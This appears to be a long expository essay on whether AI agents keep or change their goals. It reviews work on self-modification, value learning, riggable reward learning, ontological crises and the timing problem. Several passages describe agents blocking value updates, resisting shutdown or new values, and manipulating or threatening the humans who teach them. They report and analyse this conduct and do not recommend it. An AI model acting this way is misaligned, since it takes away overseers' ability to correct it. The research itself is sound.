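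The argument also assumes that competition reliably favours the fittest agents. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) shows that it need not do so among AI systems that design their own successors. In his model, each program produces new programs, and humans decide how many resources each line of descent receives. A program's fitness is its share of these resources. Fitness can fall from one generation to the next, even to zero, if every program designs a worse one. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if it is bounded and every program has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of exact copies of itself. Selection can then work because some programs do not change. But his model leaves out communication between AI systems, which drives the change of goals in Miller and colleagues' argument.

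### Agents that make small mistakes

So far, the agents have chosen correctly by whichever goal they had at the time. Everitt and colleagues also assume perfect choices when they prove that later policies serve U1 as well as the first one would have. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the same model but lets the agent make small errors. Its ε-optimizer may choose any action whose expected discounted utility is within ε of the best available. As before, each action also selects the agent's next policy.

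They prove that by step t, the agent's later policy can be worse than its initial policy by as much as the smaller of these two quantities, but no more:

ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

This loss is an expected value, measured from step t onwards. The first quantity comes from discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ when evaluated at step 1. The agent's choice at step 1 is acceptable if its total shortfall is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), which grows exponentially with t. The second quantity is all the utility that the agent could still obtain.

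Let γ be 0.9 and ε be 0.1, so that the agent starts within 1% of the maximum of 10. The possible loss grows to about 1 by step 23 and to the full 10 by step 45. Tětek and colleagues give an example of an agent that does about this badly. At each step, it can take an action worth 1 or an action worth 0. It takes the better action for 44 steps, each time selecting a slightly different policy for the next step. The 45th policy and all later ones take the action worth 0. Judged from step 1, the loss is 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error, but judged from step 45 it is the full 10. If the agent had instead kept a policy that was accurate to within 0.1 in every situation, it would never have been more than 0.1 below the best available.

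Other imperfections do not get worse in this way. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or too strong a preference for early rewards. For example, an agent whose utility function is wrong by up to 0.05 at each step can lose at most 2 × 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 1 unit out of 10, however long it runs. Such an agent might start with a bad goal, but it won't choose a later policy that it judges to be worse.

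The paperclip maximizer in the alliance was wrong only in believing that it would not meet the third agent, yet it ended up with no clips. This does not contradict the theorem, because Tětek and colleagues assume modification-independence. In their model, the agent could not have gained an ally by changing its utility function, so it would have had no reason to adopt U2. The theorem therefore does not cover mistaken beliefs when other agents respond to the agent's goal.

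The exponential loss is also a worst case. Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do so badly, and their analysis leaves out any way for human operators to correct the agent. The loss matters only to someone who cares about step 45 for its own sake. At step 1, the agent discounts that future so heavily that it regards the whole collapse as a loss of 0.097. If designers used discounting merely to make the agent's calculations manageable, they may care about the later steps much more than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues ask whether an agent that knew about its errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that its reasoning about those errors would be subject to error too.

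Later work has found another way in which individually attractive changes can add up to a bad result. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study agents that change how they learn. One of their examples is a program that sorts data points into two classes with a curve, and allows itself a more complicated curve whenever this raises its utility on the data it has. If the curves can become complicated without limit, the program can fit any data, so a good fit no longer shows that it will classify new points correctly. Wang and colleagues prove that the usual guarantees of learning hold only if there is a fixed limit on the complexity that the agent's changes can reach. They propose accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a set margin and stays within such a limit.

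Their theorem is about the ability to learn, not final goals. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) concludes that changes made to increase utility can make an agent harder to correct through later feedback. The machine with the mixed goal could have corrected its mistake but did not want to, whereas an agent that had damaged its ability to learn might be unable to correct a mistake even if it wanted to.

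*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, says it is still an open question whether guarantees about goals hold over many rounds of change in present-day AI systems. If a system revises the mechanism it uses to choose its improvements, researchers have to recheck any guarantee they established for the old one.

Language models provide some early but weak evidence that goals survive repeated change. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models released between 2024 and 2025 rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Every run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in trial conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. Across 54 runs, all six models kept returning to honesty, clarity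 and curiosity as stated values. These values remained even in a run with more than 100 revisions, although their wording kept changing. The evidence is weak because Stroganov measured the content of the prompts and not how the models behaved. The models also could not alter their own training, so any values they had learned from it could still shape each new prompt.

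## Has an agent that learns what to value changed its goal?

The agents discussed so far knew exactly what they wanted before and after each change, but a value learner is uncertain which utility function is correct. It updates on evidence about this, such as what people tell it. Suppose a value learner spends a year promoting one thing and then, after talking to its makers, starts promoting another. Whether it has dropped its old goal, as it seems to have done, depends on how it works inside.

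### Averaging and replacing

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed a design that never replaces its utility function. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, he wanted an alternative to simple reinforcement learning, in which a machine maximizes a reward signal and may end up pursuing the signal at the expense of what its designers value. Dewey's agent has a pool of candidate utility functions and a probability for each. It values an action as follows:

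value of an action = Σ over histories h of P(h | action) × [Σ over candidates V of P(V | h) × V(h)]

As *Value learners and wireheading* explains, the agent considers every history that might follow the action. For each history, it works out how probable each candidate would then be and averages the candidates' scores, weighted by those probabilities.

Suppose there are two candidates, V1 with probability 0.6 and V2 with probability 0.4. Act A scores 10 on V1 and 0 on V2, and act B scores 0 on V1 and 10 on V2. Dewey's agent, which we can call the averaging agent, can choose an act now or first get evidence that will settle which candidate is correct.

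Value of A without evidence = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Value of B without evidence = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

Value of getting the evidence first = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10

With the evidence, the agent can always pick the act that scores 10 on the correct candidate, so it seeks the evidence and would give up as many as 4 units to get it.

A replacing agent has only one utility function at a time. It now has V1, and a mechanism in its code will install V2 if the evidence favours V2. The agent knows that this will happen with probability 0.4, but it wants what V1 ranks highly and isn't uncertain about what is valuable.

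Value of blocking the update, judged by V1 = 10

Value of allowing the update, judged by V1 = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The replacing agent blocks the update, and would sacrifice up to 4 units to do so. If it fails and the evidence favours V2, it switches from A to B, just as the averaging agent does. Someone who saw only the switch could not tell the two agents apart, but offering them the evidence beforehand would reveal the difference.

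The averaging agent literally preserves a higher-level goal, because the same weighted average guides its choices before and after the evidence arrives, and only the probabilities in it change. The replacing agent was not given the goal of following whichever candidate the evidence supports, though its designers may well have had that goal. An observer could interpret the agent as having had it all along, but then the agent would welcome the evidence, and it does not.

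Many ordinary learning programs also change less than they appear to. In Q-learning, a program keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is in each situation, so it may act differently when the same situation recurs. Everitt and colleagues do not count this as self-modification, because the program follows a single policy throughout, and that policy already takes the program's whole history into account.

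The averaging agent's higher-level goal is as stable as any other goal, which can be a problem for its designers. Suppose they realize that they left out the correct candidate, V3. Only a third act, C, scores anything on V3, and C scores 0 on V1 and V2. The agent gives V3 no probability, so it expects no value from becoming an agent that does C. It accepts new evidence about its existing candidates, but it will resist having V3 added, for the same reason that the agents in Theorem 16 keep serving their original function.

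Within that limit, uncertainty can make an agent easier to control. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes agents that learn their reward function by interacting with a human expert. If the human tries to switch such an agent off, the agent treats this as evidence that being off is better than continuing, and under some assumptions about the human's rationality it does not resist. But it may ignore the command if it estimates that the human is likely to choose badly. Researchers disagree about whether this is a design flaw.

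### How present values can bias learning

An agent that learns its values from people can affect what they teach it. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) calls it "motivated value selection" when an agent manipulates this process to favour its present values. The agent might choose whom to ask, wait until that person is tired, or phrase a question to get the answer it wants. In extreme cases, it could bribe or threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

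This problem isn't limited to replacing agents. Armstrong imagines an agent that gives equal probability to two candidate goals, one that counts cakes and one that counts deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which goal is correct. If it doesn't ask, it will cause the deaths, because their average value is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, while the cake's is 0.5.

Suppose the agent scores every possible future with its present fifty-fifty weights. If it asks and learns that cake is correct, it will bake one cake, which it now scores at 0.5. If it learns that death is correct, it will cause three deaths, which it now scores at 1.5. Asking therefore scores 1 on average, and the agent prefers not to ask. In the example with acts A and B, the same mistake would reduce the value of the evidence from 10 to 5.2, below the 6 the agent can get without the evidence.

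Armstrong's remedy is to score each future with the weights the agent would have in that future. Asking is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and the agent asks. The averaging agent can do this and still follow the advice of Everitt and colleagues to judge the future by its current utility function, because that function already specifies which weights apply after each possible history. The two pieces of advice seem to conflict only if we mistake today's weights for the whole function.

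The remedy is not enough if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it predicts it will be told that cake is correct, but its weights remain fifty-fifty until it asks. Asking leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent deliberately stays ignorant. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up some utility to get the answer.

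To prevent this, Armstrong proposes a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics":

expected probability of V after any action = present probability of V

The same rule holds for ordinary beliefs. Someone who is sure that tomorrow's forecast will convince them of rain should already expect rain. In the two-candidate example, V1 will have probability 1 in six cases out of ten and 0 in the other four, so its expected probability is 0.6, the same as its current probability. The agent that foresees the answer "cake" breaks the rule, because its probability for cake is 0.5 now and will certainly be 1 if it asks. If it followed the rule, it would already be certain that cake was correct, so it would place no value on three deaths and have no reason to avoid the question.

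An agent can meet this condition and still gain by avoiding information. Suppose it can make three units of the easy candidate or one of the hard candidate, and will find out which is which before it acts. If it gives the two equal weight, it makes the easy one and expects 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Now suppose a reliable source is about to tell it that the hard candidate is the correct one. If it listened, it would make one unit of that candidate, worth 1, so it avoids the source. Its expected probability for cake is 0.5 whether or not it listens, so it still meets the condition. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition so that it also holds given any fact, such as "cake is hard". An agent that met the stronger condition could not gain by avoiding what it expected to hear. But Armstrong doesn't know how to build one in general, and he suspects that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

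### Learning that the agent can steer

Dewey's formula lets the probability of a candidate depend on the whole history, which includes the agent's own actions. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) examine the consequences in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The banker's reward function would give the child 10 and the doctor's would give 1, because banking is easier to succeed at. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

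The child asks the mother, even if doing so lowers its reward by 1 under either reward function, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by asking her and 1 by asking the father. Yet if the child asked the father, a future banker would get 10 rather than 9 and a future doctor would get 1 rather than 0, so asking him is better under both reward functions. The child accepts a certain loss by every standard it is supposedly learning about in order to end up with the one that gives higher rewards.

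Armstrong and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a small grid with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it would give the two careers equal weight until it asked. It learned to go straight for the money without asking, a choice it valued at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the reward function for becoming a doctor, that choice scored −0.1. An agent that treated the mother's answer as settled went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

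Even these manipulative agents have a constant higher-level goal. For any complete history, one can multiply each reward function's score by its probability given that history, and add up the results. The agent maximizes this single function throughout. Armstrong and colleagues point out that nobody could tell from this function alone whether the learning process was riggable. So a fixed higher-level function does not show that an agent changed only its beliefs. The child with disagreeing parents keeps its higher-level function, but it chooses a career instead of discovering which one is right.

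An agent's probabilities can even satisfy the simpler form of Armstrong's condition while the agent manipulates the outcome. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its reward function favours the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward function so that it favours its opponent. Either way, the agent has an even chance of wanting white to win. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses its reward function and then loses.

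A stronger guarantee requires the correct reward function to depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. For instance, if the child's parents are certain to agree, asking either of them only reveals what was already the case. Designers can also make a process uninfluenceable by defining the correct reward function by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function someone writes in an envelope in an hour can forge the message. If its instruction refers instead to what that person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, forging the message gains it nothing.

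This remedy requires designers to define in advance what counts as asking, or as the message that someone would have written. Armstrong and colleagues think that a process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers may therefore have to choose between an agent they can easily correct later and one that has no reason to influence what it learns.

### Replacing a goal without a fight

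Since he could not say how to build an agent that met his stronger condition, Armstrong also proposed a way to make a replacing agent accept its updates. When the agent changes from u to v, the designers add two constants to its new function:

new function = v − (expected v if the change happens) + (expected u if it does not)

The constants cancel whatever the agent would have gained or lost by changing. In the two-candidate example, suppose the agent has V1 and a signal will switch it to V2. After the switch, it will do B, which scores 10 on V2. The first adjustment subtracts that 10, and the second adds the 10 that the agent would have got from A if it had kept V1. The total is 10 whether or not the switch happens, so the agent has no reason to block the signal or cause it. Because constants do not affect the ranking of options, the agent fully pursues V1 before the switch and V2 afterwards.

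This agent changes its goal, and the change would have counted as a loss by V1 alone. What the agent tries to bring about depends entirely on whether V1 or V2 is installed. One could describe the constant total as a higher-level goal that the agent preserves, but the total doesn't by itself give the agent anything to pursue.

Before the switch, the indifferent agent gives no weight to what it will want later, so it would destroy a thousand units of value under V2 to gain one more unit of value under V1. Armstrong accepts that this may be undesirable. He also notes that the agent might not maintain the mechanism that updates its values, or might build other agents that lack it.

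### Clarifying a value one already has

People often learn about their own values just by thinking about them. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model this as splitting an option into more specific versions and valuing each one. In their example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and at first see sharing it as no better than fighting over it. On reflection, the arborist realizes she wants the seeds, and the baker realizes he wants the rind.

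Suppose the arborist values sharing the orange at 5. She expects that thinking about it will show one of two ways of sharing to be worth 8 and the other 2, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Sharing is still worth 5 on average, but after reflection she can propose the version worth 8. Thinking is worth 3 units to her, minus the value of whatever she gives up to do it. If the baker's values are the reverse of hers, they can both get 8.

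London and Mohseni prove that such reflection has positive expected value if it is free, the agent is uncertain about the result, and the agent satisfies a reflection principle. This principle requires the value the agent now gives an option to equal the value it expects to give that option after reflection. London and Mohseni assume that rational agents satisfy the principle, but acknowledge that philosophers dispute whether rationality requires such principles.

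The principle also distinguishes the averaging agent from the replacing agent. The averaging agent values A at 6. After the evidence, it will value A at 10 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4, which still averages 6. The replacing agent values A at 10 but expects to value it at 6 on average after the update. It therefore violates the principle, and the theorem gives it no reason to welcome the evidence. London and Mohseni say their results concern commitments that an agent already endorses and can specify more precisely, and they set aside experiences that transform a person's values. The arborist has learned more about what she wanted from the orange, so it would be odd to say that she had given up her goal.

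### When the old goal no longer describes anything

The arborist's old option, sharing the orange, still exists after she has divided that option into two. But an agent can also discover that the world does not contain the things its goal was about. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, an ontology being the agent's model of what exists. In one of his examples, an agent that learned classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, or do not appear at all, its utility function no longer applies to anything in the model.

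De Blanc's simplest case is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, and its utility function, U1, assigns 1 to standing in the cell at the right end and 0 to standing in any other. The agent then discovers that there are five cells. Because U1 is defined only for the four cells of the old model, the agent needs a way to translate each new cell into an old one before it can use U1.

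The most natural translation matches the right end with the right end, so that the agent should stand in cell 5. But the old goal cell was also the fourth from the left, and a translation that preserved this fact would send the agent to cell 4. De Blanc considers standing one step from the right end a less plausible answer, though not an absurd one. If we try to apply the old-goal criterion to this choice, we first need to know how much U1-utility each translation would produce, and that depends on the translation:

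| Translation used to judge | Value of adopting "right end" and standing in cell 5 | Value of adopting "fourth from the left" and standing in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right end | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth from the left | 0 | 1 |

Each translation is the best choice by its own standard. The agent cannot use U1 to choose between them, because U1 does not evaluate any of the five cells until the agent has adopted a translation.

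De Blanc proposes choosing the translation by comparing the structure of the two models. His program searches for a way to convert each model's states into the other's so that their predictions about movements and observations match as closely as possible. The best result from ten runs matched each end of the corridor with the corresponding end and divided the new middle cell about equally between the two old middle cells. The agent should therefore stand in cell 5, as intuition suggests.

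But the program did not use U1, and it would have produced the same translation for an agent whose goal was to stand at the left end. De Blanc chose to favor structural similarity, and he describes his method as ad hoc and too demanding to compute for large models. The agent's new goal may be the most faithful successor to the old one, but only by a standard that U1 does not contain.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's observations, since the possible observations stay the same when the model changes. The corridor agent can see when it is at the right end, so if its goal were to see this, it would go to cell 5 without any translation of the goal. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and it would invite the self-delusion that Hibbard wanted to prevent.

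He also suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could define utility on one model they understand and have it translated automatically to every other model the agent might adopt. The agent would then have a complete utility function from the start, and discovering the fifth cell would change only its beliefs. As with the averaging agent, it would literally have preserved its goal. If nobody supplied a translation in advance, the agent must get one after the discovery, and we can't use U1-utility to show that its choice served the old goal.

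## Can it be rational to drop a goal when the old goal does not recommend it?

The corridor agent had to translate its old goal before it could use it, so it could not use that goal to choose a translation. When an agent does understand its old goal, the goal may require a change, as it did for the threatened paperclip maximizer, or forbid one, as Gandhi's aversion to murder forbids him to take the pill. But it may also leave the choice open. If an agent can rationally make a change that its old goal leaves open, then some rational changes of goal do not serve the old goal.

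A goal can permit a change without recommending it when changing and not changing are equally good by that goal. Suppose a machine wants to make paperclips without killing anyone. It has one step left to run, and killing in that step wouldn't produce more clips. If it drops the ban on killing, it will make the same number of clips and still kill nobody, so its old goal ranks the two options equally. A small change would break this tie. The old goal would require deleting the ban if that freed a little memory for making clips, and would forbid deleting it if there were a slight chance that killing would be useful.

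### Preferences with gaps

An expected-utility maximizer assigns every outcome a number, so it can compare any two. Other agents may have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of outcomes they neither prefer one to the other nor value the two equally.

Suppose an agent prefers one bundle of clips and tacks to another only if it contains more of both. It prefers 60 clips and 40 tacks to 50 clips and 30 tacks, but it does not rank 60 clips and 40 tacks against 40 clips and 60 tacks. The agent does not value these last two bundles equally. If it did, adding one clip and one tack to the first would make it better than the second. But 61 clips and 41 tacks still include fewer tacks than the second bundle, so the agent still has no preference.

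Now suppose the agent can replace these preferences with a utility function:

U2 = 0.7 × clips + 0.3 × tacks

This function gives the first bundle a score of 54 and the second a score of 46, so the agent would choose the first. With the weights reversed, it would choose the second. The agent's old preferences don't favour either bundle, so they don't favour either set of weights. They do rule out some new goals, such as maximizing clips minus tacks. An agent with that goal would choose 30 clips and no tacks over 40 clips and 20 tacks, although the latter has more of both.

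An agent that adopts U2 keeps every preference it had, since a bundle with more of both still gets a higher score. But its old goal does not explain why a clip now counts for more than twice as much as a tack. The change also does not serve the old goal, because it does not lead to a bundle the agent used to prefer. Yet it is hard to see what would be irrational about it, since the agent has to end up with some bundle and its old preferences permit either.

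Some researchers expect capable agents to have no such gaps because others could exploit them, which is the reason Omohundro gives in the case of the traveller who drives in circles. Suppose the agent has 60 clips and 40 tacks, and someone offers to swap them for 40 clips and 60 tacks. It has no preference between the two, so it might accept. It might then swap those for 59 clips and 39 tacks for the same reason, and it would have lost a clip and a tack and gained nothing. If it had adopted U2, it would have refused the first swap. An agent that expects such offers may therefore have a reason, by its old preferences, to adopt some set of weights. But this is not a reason to choose 0.7 and 0.3 over 0.3 and 0.7, since either would have prevented the loss.

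The philosopher Adam Bales examines this expectation in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). The premises of the argument he considers are that an agent can avoid exploitation only by acting as if it maximized expected utility, and that we should expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation. He concludes that the argument fails, though he thinks the way it fails can guide how we model advanced systems. Elliott Thornley has proposed a rule that prevents losses like the one above without filling any gaps. Under this rule, the agent never chooses an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. An agent that had given up 60 clips and 40 tacks would refuse 59 and 39. As in the game with Alice, a policy can give the agent the same protection as a new goal.

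### The timing problem

The agent with gaps adopted a goal that was no worse by its old preferences. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) defend the more radical claim that an agent can drop a goal without being irrational even if it knows that dropping it means nobody will achieve it.

Their target is the argument for goal-content integrity. They point out that it is about means-rationality, which is a matter of taking suitable means to the ends one has. (Ends-rationality, or choosing one's ends for reasons, is a separate matter.) Their argument can be set out as follows:

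1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals that it has.
2. An agent that is going to abandon a goal can do everything that means-rationality requires of it while it still has the goal.
3. Once it has abandoned the goal, means-rationality no longer requires it to do anything for that goal.
4. Therefore, there need be no time at which the agent is means-irrational.

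Southan and colleagues hold that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take "a required means for achieving a goal" that the agent has. In one example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night, she decides to abandon this goal, and on Tuesday, she declines a friend's cake. Nobody offers her cake on Monday, so she misses no opportunity while she has the goal. By Tuesday, she no longer has it, so declining is not a mistake, even though it goes against her old goal.

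The old-goal criterion implies the opposite. Ronya will decline no cakes if she keeps her goal and one cake if she abandons it. If she judges by the number of cakes she will decline, then on Monday night she should keep the goal.

Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes it easier to achieve, but they deny that means-rationality forbids an agent to give up that advantage. They do not predict that machines will abandon their goals. An agent might also have other reasons to keep a goal. Gandhi could refuse the pill because he believes that murder is wrong, and a person might keep a goal because life would be worse without it. But Bostrom's argument is meant to cover intelligent agents with almost any final goal, including machines with no moral beliefs or well-being, so Southan and colleagues think its defenders cannot rely on such reasons. Locking a machine's goal in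 place would not support the argument either, because the machine would then keep the goal whether or not this was rational.

### Marian's button

The most direct objection is to step 2, because keeping a goal may be part of what the goal requires. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection and discuss it using the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. In a simplified version, the job takes two days. If she does not press a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose her goal overnight and never finish. She knows this, but she paints half the wall and does not press the button.

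On the second day, Marian has no reason to continue, because she no longer wants a blue wall. But on the first day she does want one, and she knows she will not get it unless she presses the button. Pressing it is therefore a necessary means to an end she has at the time. According to the objection, she is means-irrational on the first day, when she decides not to press it, rather than on the second, when the wall stays half blue.

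Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack something you need. By that standard, Marian would be irrational to throw away the paint for the second day. But they make an exception when the thing she will lack is the goal itself. If Marian drops her goal of finishing the wall, she will no longer have that goal on the second day, when she fails to finish. They argue that means-rationality doesn't forbid her to cause herself to fail at a goal she no longer has when she fails.

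A critic can respond that whether someone is means-irrational depends on whether she took the means she believed necessary when she had the goal, not on whether she achieved it. A painter who takes every sensible step may fail because it rains, and one who irrationally throws away her paint may succeed because a neighbour turns up with more. The date of the eventual failure therefore seems irrelevant. It is also unclear why Marian paints on the first day at all. She wants a blue wall, not a half-blue one, and without the button her first day's work does nothing to produce it.

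The exception also seems to excuse too much. Suppose a woman wants her garden to stay open to the public after her death, but it will close unless she signs a document today. If she doesn't sign, she will be dead and have no goals when the garden closes, so she won't fail at a goal she has at that time. Yet she has clearly neglected a necessary means. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer that lets someone switch it off has no goal at the time when it would have been making clips. If the timing of the failure excuses Marian, it should excuse this machine too, and agents would not be means-irrational to let others destroy them.

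A defender of the timing problem could reply that the gardener never gave up her goal, whereas a person who abandons a goal does. On this view, an agent is bound by a goal only because she adopted it, so she can release herself from it. This is plausible when someone simply changes her mind. It fits Marian less well, because on the first day she still wants a blue wall and is only allowing herself to stop wanting one.

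### Taking the means or dropping the end

The difference between changing one's mind and letting a goal lapse matters because philosophers interpret the requirement to take necessary means in two ways:

Narrow scope: if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, then rationality requires you to intend the means.

Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

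In the narrow-scope version, if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, you are required to intend the means. The wide-scope version only forbids intending the end and believing that the means is necessary while not intending the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* explains that if you have this combination of attitudes, you can comply in three ways, by intending the means, dropping the end, or giving up the belief that the means is necessary.

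The wide-scope version seems to support Southan and colleagues, since it treats dropping a goal as one way of meeting the requirement. But it applies at each moment, so it matters when Marian drops her goal. If she looks at the button, decides that she no longer cares about the wall, and walks away, she never has the forbidden combination of attitudes and is coherent throughout. Suppose instead that she goes on intending to have a blue wall for the rest of the day, believes that this requires pressing the button, and does not intend to press it. She is then incoherent on the first day, and losing her goal overnight does not change that. The narrow-scope version gives the same verdicts, since it requires her to press the button as long as she has the goal, but not after she drops it.

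The wide-scope version is controversial because it treats the three ways of complying alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that giving up the belief seems less rational than giving up the end or intending the means. For example, Marian could become coherent by persuading herself, against the evidence, that she doesn't need the button. So the fact that dropping her goal would also make her coherent doesn't show that it would be reasonable to drop it.

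A machine that rewrites its own utility function seems to be in the position of the Marian who lets her goal lapse. It still has U1 when it decides, because U1 is the standard it uses to make the decision and stays in place until the machine has rewritten it. Human intentions usually work differently, since deciding to drop one already amounts to no longer having it. A person who decides not to go to Rome thereby stops intending to go.

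Much of the disagreement appears to come from this difference between intentions and utility functions. Southan thinks of a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. People form and abandon intentions all the time, and it would be strange to call them irrational whenever they do. Many of the argument's critics instead think of a goal as something like a desire or a utility function, which ranks future outcomes whatever the agent decides. If the machine's present function ranks a future with many clips above one with few, then by deciding to stop caring about clips, the machine chooses the future it ranks lower.

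Coherence is also different from having good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* says we should expect some divergence between what it would be coherent for a person to do and what she ought to do. Suppose the blue paint would keep damp out of Marian's house. She would then have a reason to finish the wall on the second day, even if dropping her goal had been coherent. But this reason comes from the value of a dry house, and an argument about agents with arbitrary final goals can't assume that each of them has a similar reason.

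### Which day's goal should score the wall?

We can also state the dispute as a disagreement about how to evaluate the second day. Let s be the state of the wall at the end of that day. Let u1 be the function that Marian has on the first day, which assigns 1 to a blue wall and 0 to any other, and let u2 be the function that she has on the second. She could compare her options by either of these quantities:

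Scored by today's function: E[u1(s)]

Scored by the function she will have then: E[u2(s)]

Suppose that if she presses the button, she keeps u1 and finishes the wall with probability 0.9, since rain might stop her. If she doesn't press it, she will want the wall to stay half blue, and it certainly will. Pressing is worth 0.9 by today's function and not pressing is worth 0, so she should press. But if we judge each option by the function she would have after choosing it, pressing is worth 0.9 and not pressing is worth 1, so she should not press.

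The second method, used by the hedonistic agent, is to look for goals that are easy to satisfy. This method should not be attributed to Southan and colleagues, because they do not claim that Marian has any reason to drop her goal. If she adopted no new goal, u2 would give every state of the wall the same score, and the choice between 0 and 1 for that score would be arbitrary. Yet under the second method, she should press the button if the score is 0 but not if it is 1.

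Their argument instead corresponds to counting the times at which she neglects a required means to a goal she has at that time. Whether this count favours the button depends on the point at issue in the delay objection:

| How Marian evaluates her options | Press the button | Don't press it | Verdict on dropping the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's function scores the wall | 0.9 | 0 | Forbidden |
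| The function she will have then scores the wall | 0.9 | 1 | Required |
| Count of neglected means, if the button is not a required means | 0 | 0 | Left open |
| Count of neglected means, if the button is a required means | 0 | 1 | Forbidden |

(Higher numbers are better in the first two rows and worse in the last two.)

For an expected-utility maximizer, the first row follows from the definition, so the timing problem casts doubt only on the broader claim that any agent good at choosing means will keep its final goals. Such an agent might form intentions and carry them out well without having a function that ranks every possible future. To show that this agent would be irrational to drop a goal, one would have to show that it should judge the future by what it wants now.

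A short-sighted agent can be indifferent to losing its goal, but on Southan and colleagues' view, so can an agent that looks ahead. Suppose a machine can make 10 clips today in either of two ways, and the second also replaces its goal with making cakes. If it considers only today's clips, the two are equally good. If it also considers tomorrow, when it would make another 10 clips with its old goal and none with the new one, it prefers the first way, which yields 20 clips in total instead of 10. Marian does look ahead and can foresee the half-blue wall, but on their view she may still regard it as irrelevant, because she will not want a blue wall by then.

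Some ordinary desires are what Derek Parfit called conditional on their own persistence. A person who books a restaurant for tonight wants to eat there if she is still hungry. If she expects to lose her appetite, she has no reason to take a pill to keep it. Other desires are not conditional. Gandhi wants murders to be prevented even if he stops objecting to them, which is why the prospect of losing his objection horrifies him.

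A utility function can represent either kind of desire. Suppose Marian's function on the first day assigns 1 to a blue wall that she still wants, 0 to an unfinished wall that she still wants, and some number k to any outcome in which she has stopped caring. Pressing the button is worth 0.9 and not pressing it is worth k. She should press the button if k is below 0.9 and should not if k is above 0.9. If k is exactly 0.9, she may do either, much like Armstrong's agent, whose designers compensate it for a change of goal. Giving up a goal can be consistent with what such an agent wants now, but this is because its present goal already determines how much the loss matters.

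### Desires chosen at random

In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory to study how often an agent that does judge the future by its present desires would favour keeping them. He observes that Bostrom counsels humility about a superintelligence's ends but not about the means it would use, so he imagines an agent called Sia whose basic desires are unknown. He finds that even if Sia's desires were selected at random, rationality would bias her towards preserving them.

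An invented example shows how such a bias can arise. Sia must go through one of two doors. Each leads to a choice between two outcomes, and her utility for each of the four outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1. Behind the first door, she keeps her desires, so she will choose whichever outcome she now likes better. Behind the second, she will have new random desires, so by her present standards she is equally likely to choose either. The first door is therefore worth the higher of its two utilities, and the second is worth the average of its two. If m is that average, the probability that the first door is better is 1 − m², because both of its utilities would have to be below m for it to be worse. Averaging over all the possible values of m gives

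Probability that Sia prefers the first door = 1 − 7/24 = 17/24, or about 0.71

If she would keep her desires behind both doors, she would prefer the second door with probability 0.5. Because she would lose her desires behind the second door, she prefers it in only 7 cases out of 24. In those cases, the outcomes there are good enough to make up for choosing badly between them. If both doors led to the same two outcomes, she would never do better by changing her desires.

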